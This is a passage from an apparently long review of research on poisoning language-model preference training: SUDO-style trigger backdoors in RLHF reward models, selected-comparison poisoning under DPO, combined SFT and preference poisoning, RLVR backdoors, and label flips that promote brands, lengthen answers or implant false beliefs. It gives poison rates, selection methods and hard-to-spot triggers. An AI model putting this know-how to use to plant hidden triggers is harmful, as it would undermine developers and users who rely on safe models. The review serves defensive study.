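| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,126 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

One passage of the paper misprints the lowest rate as 0.05 percent. The correct rate is 0.5 percent, or 212 of the dataset's 42,537 comparisons. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) confirms the dataset's size.

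The first row shows that SUDO has no effect on a reward model trained on clean data. With 212 poisoned comparisons, the 7B model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5 percent of triggered pairs, while its accuracy on clean prompts did not fall. At any of these poisoning rates, a developer who tested only on clean prompts would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

If a reward model agrees with honest annotators 74 percent of the time and the trigger reverses every one of its judgments, its accuracy on triggered prompts would be 26 percent, not zero. Poisoning 212 comparisons took the 7B model about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and poisoning 5 percent of the data took it nearly all the way, which explains why adding more poison had so little further effect. Differences of a point or two in the table could be due to chance on a test of this size, and Rando and Tramèr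 give only one figure per setting, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

They also looked at the gap between the two scores. When the trigger was present, a poisoned reward model most strongly favored the harmful answer on the same pairs where a clean model was most confident that the safe answer was better. This pattern became clearer as the poison rate rose.

Selecting which comparisons to poison, instead of picking them at random, made no consistent difference. One test poisoned only the comparisons with the widest gap in harmfulness, as measured by a clean reward model. For the 7B model, this worked worse for the attacker than random selection at a 0.5 percent poisoning rate, with triggered accuracy at 49.1 percent, but better at a 3 percent rate, with accuracy at 29.0 percent. Another test poisoned only conversations about murder. At a 0.5 percent rate, accuracy was 54.4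 percent, so the reward model still favored the safe answer, but at 1 percent accuracy fell to 36.3 percent. Rando and Tramèr say they used the same test sets for all their reward models, so poisoning conversations about murder apparently reversed the scores on other harmful subjects too.

The choice of trigger made little difference. Six alternatives, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a string of random characters, gave similar results.

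### Why a few hundred labels are enough

Only the attacker types SUDO, so all the labels on prompts containing it are poisoned. The attacker therefore doesn't have to outvote honest annotators, unlike in the earlier example of 100 people judging one pair.

A simplified reward model makes the point exact. Let h measure how harmful an answer is, and let t be 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 when it does not:

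score = −a × h + b × t × h

The number a sets how strongly the model penalizes harm in general, and b sets how much the trigger offsets that penalty. In every honest comparison t is 0, so the second term vanishes. The 42,325 honest comparisons therefore determine a but don't affect b, which depends only on the attacker's 212 comparisons. When b exceeds a, the harmful answer scores higher whenever the trigger is present. If the attacker's labels are exact reversals of honest ones, the best fit is b = 2a, which gives each triggered pair its old gap with the opposite sign, the pattern Rando and Tramèr observed.

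With unlimited training, this simplified model would reverse completely after a few poisoned comparisons. But a real network initially treats SUDO as an irrelevant word and has to learn, in a limited number of training steps, that it changes the meaning of everything before it. This would explain why the reversal was only partial with 212 examples and nearly complete with about 2,000.

If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned comparisons should matter more than their share of the dataset, and adding honest data would protect a reward model much less than one might hope. The experiments cannot settle this because Rando and Tramèr kept the dataset the same size, so the number and the share always rose together.

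### Results for the policy

Corrupting the language model that answers users took about ten times as much poison. The researchers gave each trained language model 224 test prompts, with and without the SUDO trigger, and scored the answers with a clean 7B reward model. The trigger had a clear effect when 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned, and a stronger effect at 10 percent. In the published sample answers, the language models trained with 1 and 4 percent poison still refused or dodged triggered requests.

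The threshold was the same for the 7B and 13B policies, and Rando and Tramèr conclude that model size does not affect robustness. This comparison can't support much of a conclusion, because the larger policy has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and the researchers trained both against 7B reward models to save compute.

They ran several variations with the 7B policy at a poison rate of 3 percent, which was too low for the standard attack:

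| Variation at 3% poison | Result |
|---|---|
| A second pass of PPO over the prompts | The trigger works, but less well than at 5% with one pass |
| Poison only in conversations about murder | The trigger works on that topic, with limited effect on others |
| Training on helpfulness as well as harmlessness | No change in how well the attack generalizes |

Rando and Tramèr infer from the first variation that the poison rate matters more than the total number of triggered prompts the policy is trained on, since two passes at 3 percent had a weaker effect than one pass at 5 percent despite including more triggered prompts. But the two runs also used different reward models, and this alone could explain the weaker result. The reward model trained with 3 percent poison still scored the safe answer higher on 38.2 percent of triggered pairs, compared with 28.2 percent for the one trained with 5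 percent.

Training on murder prompts had a much narrower effect on the policy than on the reward model. The reward model would have rewarded harmful answers on many subjects, but this was not enough to make the policy produce them on subjects where it had never been trained with the trigger.

These results are distributions of scores, not counts of the harmful requests the policies carried out. "About 5 percent" is therefore the poisoning rate at which triggered answers began to score visibly worse. Some of the low-scoring answers were of little use to an attacker. At 10 percent poison, for example, the 13B policy answered many triggered requests with only "Sure thing!" Rando and Tramèr also caution that models this small contain little dangerous knowledge.

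The evidence that the policies behaved normally without the trigger is also weaker than it looks. Average harmlessness scores on ordinary prompts held steady, which the researchers take as a sign that the attack would be hard to notice. But both policies trained with 10 percent poison answered some untriggered harmful requests with only three dots. The poison may not be the cause, because even the unpoisoned policies often replied "Sorry, what?" to such requests. Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as brittle and had to tune it by hand to avoid useless text. A developer would be unlikely to release any of these models, so the study is better evidence about whether a trigger can work than about whether a careful review would catch it.

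SFT alone did not produce a universal trigger. When the researchers trained 7B models only to imitate the preferred answers, at poison rates of 5 and 10 percent, adding SUDO to unseen prompts did not make the answers more harmful. They conclude that the behavior spreads to new subjects because of RLHF. A possible reason is that a reward model is trained on both answers and can learn that harmfulness separates them, while SFT uses only the preferred answer.

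This finding does not hold for SFT in general. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced refusals with compliant answers in 2 percent of a set of refusal examples. This made a trigger work on more than 90 percent of unseen harmful requests before any preference training. Their attacker supplied openly harmful text for the model to imitate, whereas Rando and Tramèr's could only mark the worse of the existing replies as preferred.

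### Why the policy resisted longer

PPO can reinforce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt only if the policy generates one, which will rarely happen at a low poison rate. Suppose the starting model generates one answer per prompt and answers one in ten triggered prompts harmfully. A single pass over the data would then produce about 21 such answers for PPO to reward at a poison rate of 0.5 percent, and about 210 at 5 percent. The other 95 percent or more of the prompts train the policy to refuse, and it will tend to refuse the triggered ones too.

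The reward signal is also weaker at low poisoning rates. With 212 poisoned comparisons, the 7B reward model still scored the safe answer higher on 42.5 percent of triggered pairs, so many of its scores would have pushed the policy back toward refusing. A lightly poisoned reward model also gives the two answers closer scores, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model can more easily cancel the remaining push toward the harmful answer. Poisoning more of the data helps the attacker by making the reward model more consistent and by showing the policy more triggered prompts.

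Rando and Tramèr suggest another explanation. Human annotators disagree so often that RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels, and this tolerance might extend to malicious ones. Their own results count against this explanation. PPO doesn't use the labels, so any tolerance for wrong ones would have to be in the reward model, which learns from them directly and was compromised at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent.

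The two-stage design can't be the whole explanation either, because DPO has no separate reward model and shows something similar. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that randomly chosen poison had to reach about 4 to 5 percent under DPO too. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO ranked the attacker's answer higher on nearly all the poisoned training pairs but wrote such answers only some of the time on new prompts. It seems easier for a model to learn which of two given answers to favor than to learn to write the favored kind itself.

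### How realistic the setup was

**One person writes the prompt and ranks the replies.** Anthropic's project worked this way, and it helps the attacker more than any other part of the design. If a second, randomly chosen annotator ranked the replies, most prompts containing SUDO would be labeled honestly, and the reward model would learn that the word changes nothing. The 212 comparisons were enough because only the attacker labeled prompts containing the word. Rando and Tramèr mention this safeguard, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider universal triggers less practical than other attacks because the annotator must be able to add them to prompts. A corrupt vendor could still get around the safeguard by assigning both tasks to people it controls.

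The simulation also differs from Anthropic's procedure in a way that Rando and Tramèr do not discuss. Bai and colleagues had workers on the harmlessness task select the more harmful reply, so a real attacker would have had to select the safer one. Because the conversation continued from the selected reply, this would have steered it away from the harmful material that the attack depends on. But such choices would have looked like honest confusion. In an early version of the task, workers had to provoke the model and then choose the least harmful reply, and Bai and colleagues noticed that some workers confused the two aims and mislabeled the data.

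The attack assumes that PPO reuses the annotators' prompts. Rando and Tramèr call this assumption crucial, and they report no runs without it. If no PPO prompt contained the trigger, the policy would never receive a reward for answering harmfully when the trigger appears.

Anthropic did reuse its prompts, but Bai and colleagues mixed the 137,000 from their collected data with 369,000 that a language model had written. The roughly 2,100 triggered prompts that make up 5 percent of the harmlessness data would have been about 0.4 percent of that mixture. To reach 5 percent of it, an attacker would have needed about 25,000 triggered prompts, more than half the number of harmlessness comparisons. It is uncertain whether the attack needs that share, because Rando and Tramèr never varied the two rates separately. The language model might also have copied the trigger into some of the new prompts,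 since it worked from small batches of human examples. Even so, the dilution makes 5 percent look optimistic for an attacker facing the recipe on which the study is based.

The assumption that nobody checks the data also favors the attacker, though less than it might seem. A search for harmful text would not help in a dataset of deliberately harmful requests. However, Bai and colleagues' spot-checks of workers' writing might have caught someone who ended message after message with SUDO, and a simple count of unusual words would have found the trigger 2,100 times. A trigger made of a few extra question marks would have been much harder to spot, and it worked about as well in the reward model.

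**The replies came from models other than the one under attack.** Anthropic's workers had talked mostly to models with 52 billion parameters, and Rando and Tramèr used those recorded conversations to train LLaMA-2. This probably weakened the simulated attack. Someone chatting with the model under attack could keep rewording a request until one of the two replies was plainly harmful. The simulated attacker had to use random pairs, and in many of them neither reply is harmful. Sanderson and colleagues print one pair in which both replies evade a question about attacking a politician, and flipping its label teaches a model almost nothing about compliance. But a real annotator who joined a project after several rounds of safety training might also rarely see a harmful reply to reward.

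**The SFT data were poisoned too.** Because the models had learned to imitate the attacker's preferred answers before PPO began, they may have been more likely to produce a harmful answer when the trigger was present. Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that the attack also works after clean SFT, but give no figures. Sanderson and colleagues tested this on the same harmlessness data and found that poisoning 5 percent of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect after PPO when the SFT data were clean. With Llama-3 8B, the trigger made answers more harmful only when both datasets were poisoned. They used a different trigger and different training settings, so their result does not refute the footnote, but the 5 percent threshold is well supported only for an attacker who can poison both datasets.

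The number of people needed to reach that threshold depends on the project. Rando and Tramèr think 5 percent might be impractical. Anthropic's most prolific workers each supplied 4 percent of the data on average, which would come to some 1,700 harmlessness comparisons each if they divided that work evenly. One of them could have corrupted the reward model with an eighth of those comparisons. Corrupting the policy would have taken more than that worker's entire output, even with SUDO in every prompt, so the worker would have needed to label more comparisons or get a colleague's help. An occasional contributor could not have done this, but a vendor could have, as could someone who controlled 40 of a project's 400 accounts.

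## How the training method changes the amount of poison needed

The 5 percent threshold from the 2023 study applies to PPO with a reward model. A developer can also train on comparisons directly with DPO, or use rewards that a program computes. Kusaka and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, so in theory the same corrupt labels would produce the same model with PPO or DPO if training reached that optimum. Real training stops well before that, and the amount of poison needed in experiments ranges from about 0.5 percent to more than 5 percent.

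### Random and selected comparisons under DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated the 2023 attack with DPO on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters each. They used the same 42,537 harmlessness comparisons. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

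The researchers tried four ways of choosing which comparisons to poison, the simplest being random choice. The most effective was to train a model on the honest data first, calculate how strongly it had learned to prefer the chosen answer in each comparison, and poison the comparisons where that preference was strongest. Two more elaborate methods, which also considered the direction of each comparison's training update or the variety of the prompts, were not clearly more effective.

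An unpoisoned reward model scored the answers to 200 test prompts to measure the damage. The table gives the average drop in score when the trigger was present, after five passes over the training data. Figures near zero mean the trigger had little or no effect.

| Poison rate | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
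| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Selection helps the attacker, but the paper's headline figure of 0.5 percent is its most favorable case. The strongest support for that figure comes from a second measure on Llama 2, in which GPT-4 rated answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). After five passes, answers averaged 3.42 with 0.5 percent selected poison and 3.43 with 4 percent random poison. After two passes, 0.5 percent selected poison produced an average of only 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for the same amount of random poison. In the table, about 1 percent of selected poison matches or nearly matches 4 percent of random poison on all three models, so selection would still reduce the poison needed by about three-quarters.

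In the abstract of their preprint, Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast 0.5 percent poison for DPO with at least 4 percent for PPO, but the PPO figure comes from random poison. When they trained models with both methods on data with 10 percent random poison, they got similar results. They conclude that DPO is no more vulnerable than PPO to random poisoning.

An annotator who labels pairs as they arrive cannot select pairs this way, because the method requires the whole dataset and a model to train on it. A vendor or an intruder with the finished file could, provided they had a model similar enough to the developer's. The best pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent. The researchers compared only the lists and did not test whether poison selected with one model works on another. It might, since a pair with one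 plainly harmful answer could be useful against any model.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poison. On Mistral, flipping 25 percent of the labels, chosen by the same method, did as much damage as flipping half at random, which leaves no consistent preference in either direction. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt more than 10,000 comparisons to match the effect of meaningless labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this impractical.

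### Why selection works better against DPO

Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection method, based on a clean reward model's scores, but it gave no consistent advantage. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it, because the attacker's labels affect the policy only through the reward model. They did not test this explanation with their own PPO runs.

Part of the difference may come from how DPO weights its training steps. Let m be the score gap by which the current policy favors the safe answer. If the attacker has flipped the label, the step's weight is sigmoid(m). A pair the policy ranks evenly gets a weight of 0.5, and a pair with a gap of 2 gets 0.88. Because the weight stays below 1, choosing pairs with wide gaps can at most double the weight of an even pair, which is too little to explain a fourfold reduction in the poison needed on its own.

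The content of the selected pairs probably matters more. A wide gap suggests that one answer is clearly safe and the other clearly harmful, whereas many random pairs contain no harmful answer. DPO trains the policy directly on both answers, so the policy learns more from a better pair. In RLHF, the pair trains only the reward model, and the policy still has to generate a harmful answer itself.

Poisoning DPO training may not make a model reliably write the attacker's preferred answers. DPO rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and it can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely without making the chosen one likely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* gives this as a possible reason why its models learned to rank the attacker's answers higher but wrote them only some of the time.

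Training settings also change the amount of poison needed. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the trigger became stronger with more passes over the data and with a lower β, which lets the model drift further from its starting point. The same poisoned data may therefore be harmless in one training run and harmful in another.

### Poisoning SFT and DPO together

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the data for the two stages may come from different suppliers. Sanderson and colleagues tested attacks in which someone poisons both datasets. They used Llama-3 8B and the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3.

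Their SFT data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests answered with refusals. The attacker replaced some of the refusals with compliant answers and added a trigger, an everyday English sentence less conspicuous than SUDO, to the requests. For preference training, the researchers used the harmlessness comparisons from the earlier studies, added the same trigger to randomly chosen prompts, and flipped the labels. They then gave each model 250 new harmful requests and checked whether it complied.

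Honest preference training seemed to remove the trigger that SFT had planted. One pass of clean DPO or PPO brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models. The results changed when the attacker also poisoned the comparisons, as these figures for DPO on Qwen3 1.7B show:

| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned comparisons in DPO | Corrupt records (approx.) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
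| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat 0.5 plus 1 percent as the same budget as 1.5 percent, although the percentages are of datasets of very different sizes. The 0.5 percent of refusals is about 22 examples, so the split attack needed roughly 30 percent fewer corrupt records than the attack on comparisons alone. The attack in the last row is larger than the successful split in percentage terms, but it used fewer records.

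To get this reduction, the attacker must place openly harmful answers in the SFT data, whereas someone who only flips labels writes no suspicious text. The difference between 92.8 and 100 percent is also only 18 of the 250 requests, and every agreement counts equally toward the success rate, including one answer that offered to help but gave no harmful detail.

Sanderson and colleagues describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack appears negligible on its own. This is an exaggeration for DPO, because an attacker with 1.5 percent of the comparisons and no access to the SFT data still succeeded on more than 90 percent of requests. That 1.5 percent is less than half the 4 to 5 percent that random poison needed in the study by Pathmanathan and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues used newer models and a different trigger, and under DPO they trained all of the model's weights instead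 of using LoRA. Any of these differences could explain the lower threshold.

### PPO needs both

With PPO, poisoning only the refusals or only the comparisons did not make the trigger work at the rates tested, but poisoning both did on the larger models. On Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals and 5 percent of the comparisons was enough to make triggered answers clearly worse. The combined attack failed on Qwen3 1.7B even with 2 percent of the refusals and 10 percent of the comparisons poisoned.

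This pattern fits the explanation that PPO can only reinforce what the policy writes. A model trained on clean SFT data refuses nearly every harmful request, so the corrupt reward model has few harmful answers to reward. A few poisoned SFT examples lead the model to produce some harmful answers, which PPO can then reinforce.

In a three-stage experiment, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5 percent poison. The last stage largely failed to revive the SFT trigger on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, while a trigger planted during DPO survived into PPO much better. These results count against their conclusion that clean preference training deactivates the SFT trigger without eliminating it, because PPO should have revived a trigger that was only dormant. Poisoned comparisons seem more likely to stop preference training from removing the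 SFT trigger than to revive it afterward.

The attacks also need to share a trigger to help each other. In a test on Llama-3 8B, the researchers gave the SFT attacker and the preference attacker different triggers, and neither attack helped the other. With DPO, the preference attacker's trigger lowered the average score from 1.14 to −5.23, while the SFT attacker's lowered it only to 0.44. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Two unrelated attackers at different suppliers would therefore gain little from each other's work, whereas a single attacker or a coordinated group could use the same trigger for both attacks.

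Clean preference training may remove only the behavior that its comparisons address. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers poisoned the worked reasoning used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then gave the model two passes of DPO on 10,000 clean comparisons of mathematical solutions. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 50 percent. Sanderson and colleagues instead used comparisons from a harmlessness dataset, which directly addressed the behavior the attacker had implanted.

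### The disagreement with the 2023 study

Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that their attack also works after clean SFT, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found that it needs poison in both stages. The two studies used the same comparisons and reused the poisoned prompts during PPO, but they differed in several other ways.

**The starting model's behavior.** Rando and Tramèr trained LLaMA-2 to imitate the preferred answers in Anthropic's conversations, many of which are evasive or only mildly disapproving. Sanderson and colleagues included 4,500 explicit refusals in their training data, so their clean model probably gave PPO far fewer harmful answers to reinforce. This seems the most likely explanation because it also accounts for the large effect of 22 poisoned SFT examples.

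Sanderson and colleagues drew their test requests from the same collection as the refusals in their SFT data, so SFT had already trained the model to refuse very similar requests. Rando and Tramèr's test prompts came from the Anthropic dataset and resembled the prompts used in PPO.

An ordinary sentence may be harder for a model to pick out than an odd word in capitals. Sanderson and colleagues used LoRA for PPO and set β to 0.3, while Rando and Tramèr tuned their settings by hand.

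To settle the matter, someone would have to change these factors one at a time, starting with the refusals. The 2026 results don't prove that an attack on the reward model never works on its own, since a poisoning rate above 5 percent might be enough. The 2026 setup is probably the better guide for current developers, because explicit refusal training is closer to how modern assistants learn to handle harmful requests.

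### Rewards that a program checks

In reinforcement learning on rule-checked rewards, the policy writes several answers to a problem and a program scores each one, so a corrupt annotator has no preference label to flip. According to *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a common rule checks whether the answer is correct and has the required format.

Developers often combine such rewards with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

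advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable. If one of eight answers passes the check and scores 1 while the rest score 0, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that problem. As with PPO, training can only reinforce an answer the policy has generated, but GRPO strongly reinforces a rare correct answer.

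GRPO needs no outside preference labels when a rule checks the answers, but its formula works with scores from any source. Sanderson and colleagues' argument that GRPO is robust to preference poisoning because it uses no such labels therefore holds only for rule-checked rewards. Many tasks have no rule to check, so a person or a model must supply the score. A corrupt human grader can raise or lower it directly, and a model grader trained on poisoned comparisons creates the same problem as a corrupt reward model.

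GRPO could magnify a slight bias in a grader. Suppose eight answers are equally good, four of them mention a certain brand, and the grader gives those four 0.51 and the others 0.50. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the grader had given 1 and 0. Real differences in quality would usually outweigh such a small bias, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model would limit its effect. None of the studies described here tested GRPO with a poisoned grader.

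An attacker can also corrupt the problems instead of the scores. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming. They left the checking program unchanged, but wrote the prompts so that the policy would also lose its reward if it refused a harmful request. With the trigger, five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters then gave harmful answers to 60 to 76 percent of test requests, compared with 11 to 26 percent after clean training. A request counted if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The trigger was a long set of instructions, which a reviewer could spot more easily than one word.

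Guo and colleagues compared this attack with poisoned SFT and with Rando and Tramèr's RLHF attack at a 5 percent poisoning rate. About 50 poisoned SFT examples were as effective as the 200 poisoned problems used in this attack, and the RLHF attack was the least effective. This supports Sanderson and colleagues' finding that a poisoned reward model does not easily change a policy that already refuses.

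| Training method | What the attacker corrupts | How the corruption reaches the policy | Smallest amount that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Comparisons | The policy trains on the attacker's preferred answers | About 0.5 to 1% if selected; 1.5% if random |
| PPO | Comparisons and the prompts reused in training | The policy must write a harmful answer, which the reward model then scores highly | About 5%, with some poison in SFT as well |
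| Rule-checked rewards | Training problems | The policy must write a harmful answer that also passes the check | About 200 problems, or 2% |

These amounts come from different models, triggers and definitions of success, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods precisely. The percentages may also be misleading for larger datasets, because Guo and colleagues found that the attack worked about equally well on larger and smaller datasets as long as the number of poisoned problems stayed the same. The 2023 experiments did not establish whether this is also true for reward models.

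### Newer preference methods and larger models

Some developers collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer instead of a choice between two. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on such ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) compared KTO with DPO on Zephyr-7B, using 2,000 examples, 10 percent of them poisoned. The attacker was an ordinary user who got the model to state that an invented animal exists, then upvoted the false answer.

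With KTO, the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picked the false claim rose from 5 percent to as much as 65 percent. With DPO on the same data, the reported effect was 11 percent. This gap is large, although Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable. It may arise partly because KTO's loss directly rewards a higher probability for each upvoted answer, while DPO can satisfy a label by lowering the probability of the rejected answer. The comparison used one model and one poison rate, so the gap might be smaller in other settings.

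Another experiment varied the amount of honest data in KTO training on false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false claim 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before the attack. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

DPO can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data look harmless. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), further training on ten harmless comparisons, presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, made proprietary and open-weight models more willing to answer harmful requests. The attacker supplied the whole training set, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ten such comparisons hidden among thousands. Still, it shows that a safety check on the text of each comparison can miss the preferences' combined effect.

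An attacker can poison preference data even when annotators label it honestly. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks models that process both images and text by making imperceptible changes to training images. Annotators still choose the better answer, but DPO teaches the model the attacker's preference. The attack worked on four such models with small amounts of poison. A developer who screened only the annotators would miss the altered images.

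Larger models may be easier to poison, though the evidence is thin. Sanderson and colleagues' combined PPO attack failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and worked on the larger ones, but Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes research in which implanted triggers survived later safety training, most persistently in the largest models. Those researchers didn't implant the triggers by corrupting a few preference labels, so their result doesn't show whether larger models take less poison.

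## Experiments that shift a model's preferences and opinions

Some attackers may want to influence ordinary conversations rather than produce harmful answers. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its product, for example, and a political group might want it to repeat a slogan. Without a trigger, honest labels counteract the attacker's, and Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25 percent of a dataset's labels to make a model more harmful in general. Attacks on narrower targets have worked with a far smaller share of the labels, because few honest labels concern a single answer or brand.

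### Promoting or demoting one answer

Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who tries to promote or demote one answer and can only flip labels. To promote the answer, the attacker finds comparisons in which people rejected a similar answer and flips those labels, starting with the closest matches. To demote it, the attacker flips the labels on comparisons in which people preferred a similar answer.

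For the language model test, the researchers trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on the harmlessness labels in a 30,000-record release of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They tried to promote the answer in the dataset that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest, the hardest cases for an attacker. Flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, or about 90, succeeded 100 percent of the time in both directions. The answer that had scored lowest now scored at least as high as every alternative in the test, and accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed.

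Wu and colleagues attribute this result to repetition. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, so the same answers appear in many comparisons. An attacker who flips most of the labels on one answer controls nearly all the evidence about it, much as an attacker who uses a secret trigger controls all the labels on prompts that contain it.

The same kind of attack was less effective in simulated robot-control tasks, where the attacker promoted a sequence of movements. Flipping 10 percent of the labels produced a success rate of about 90 percent in one environment but just over 50 percent in two others. The researchers ran those experiments five times each but ran the language model experiment only once, because it required so much computing. The 0.3 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to datasets in which each answer appears once.

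They also used poisoned reward models to train a policy. This time the target was a randomly chosen answer, which the policy gave less than 1 percent of the time before the attack.

| Labels flipped | Policy gives the target answer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 93% |
| 3% | 93.5% |
| 5% | 99% |

The attack's effect was already close to its maximum at 1 percent poison, so a lower rate might also have worked. Rando and Tramèr's policies needed about 5 percent, but their attacker wanted harmful answers on every subject, while this one wanted to promote a single text. The table covers one target in one training run, and another target might have been harder to promote.

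### Making every answer longer

Length is a much broader target, because every answer has a length. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose it in *RLHFPoison* because AI companies commonly charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), so longer answers cost more. Their attack, RankPoison, flips labels on comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer. It skips pairs whose two answers get very different scores from a clean reward model, since flipping those would damage the model's safety training. From the remaining pairs, it picks those with the largest difference in length.

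The researchers flipped 5 percent of the harmlessness labels (roughly 16,000) in the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. For comparison, they flipped 5 percent at random from the pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

| Labels | Average answer length | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 tokens | n/a | 7.4% |
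| 5% flipped at random | 74 tokens | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 86 tokens | 73.1% | 9.9% |

Answers became about a third longer. In one example, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb grew from 46 tokens to 127, mostly by repeating its warnings. Wang and colleagues say the attack preserves safety. This overstates the result, since the share of harmful answers also rose by a third.

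The reward model changed less than the policy did. A clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5 percent of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2 percent. The attack removed a preference for shorter answers but created little preference for longer ones.

*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Wu and colleagues, reports that the attack failed at a poison rate of 1 percent and needed at least 3 percent, or about 10,000 flips. Above 5 percent it became weaker again, because the attacker was running out of suitable pairs. The 10,000 flips for a modest change in length are far more than the 90 for one answer in the other LLaMA-7B experiment, though the two experiments measured different things. Honest labels on any subject also teach the model something about length, so an attacker trying to change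 length competes with much more of the dataset.

RankPoison can also work with a trigger, even though the attacker cannot edit prompts. The researchers used the word "How", which already appears in many questions, and flipped labels only on those questions. The resulting model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70 percent of questions with the trigger and 54 percent of the others. Such a common word would not stand out in a search for odd vocabulary. But the attack also raised the share of harmful answers from 8.5 to 14.3 percent on questions without the trigger.

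A real attacker would struggle to choose the labels this carefully. RankPoison requires the whole dataset and a clean reward model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is hard to obtain. An annotator could still follow a cruder rule, such as favoring the longer answer whenever two seem about equally good, and that would be hard to distinguish from a sincere preference for detail.

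### Praising or disparaging a named group

An attacker who can inject comparisons can write the desired opinion directly into the data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention one of six names: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, Refugees or Shell. For each name, they ran one attack to promote it and another to disparage it. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite well-liked answers to mention the name in the desired tone, then added comparisons in which the rewritten answers won.

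They poisoned two datasets: 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic and 349,000 comparisons derived from Reddit votes. The attacker added 2,000 comparisons to the Anthropic data (4.6 percent) and 3,500 to the Reddit data (1 percent). The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the attacker's answer above the one people had originally preferred.

| Dataset and tone | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
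|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, praise | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Anthropic, criticism | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Reddit, praise | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Reddit, criticism | 67.4% | 88.5% |

Accuracy on honest comparisons stayed at about 72 percent for both datasets. On the Reddit data, even an unpoisoned reward model scored most of the attacker's answers higher, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more smoothly than people on Reddit do. Poisoning therefore raised that share by 21 to 29 points there, compared with about 65 points on Anthropic's data.

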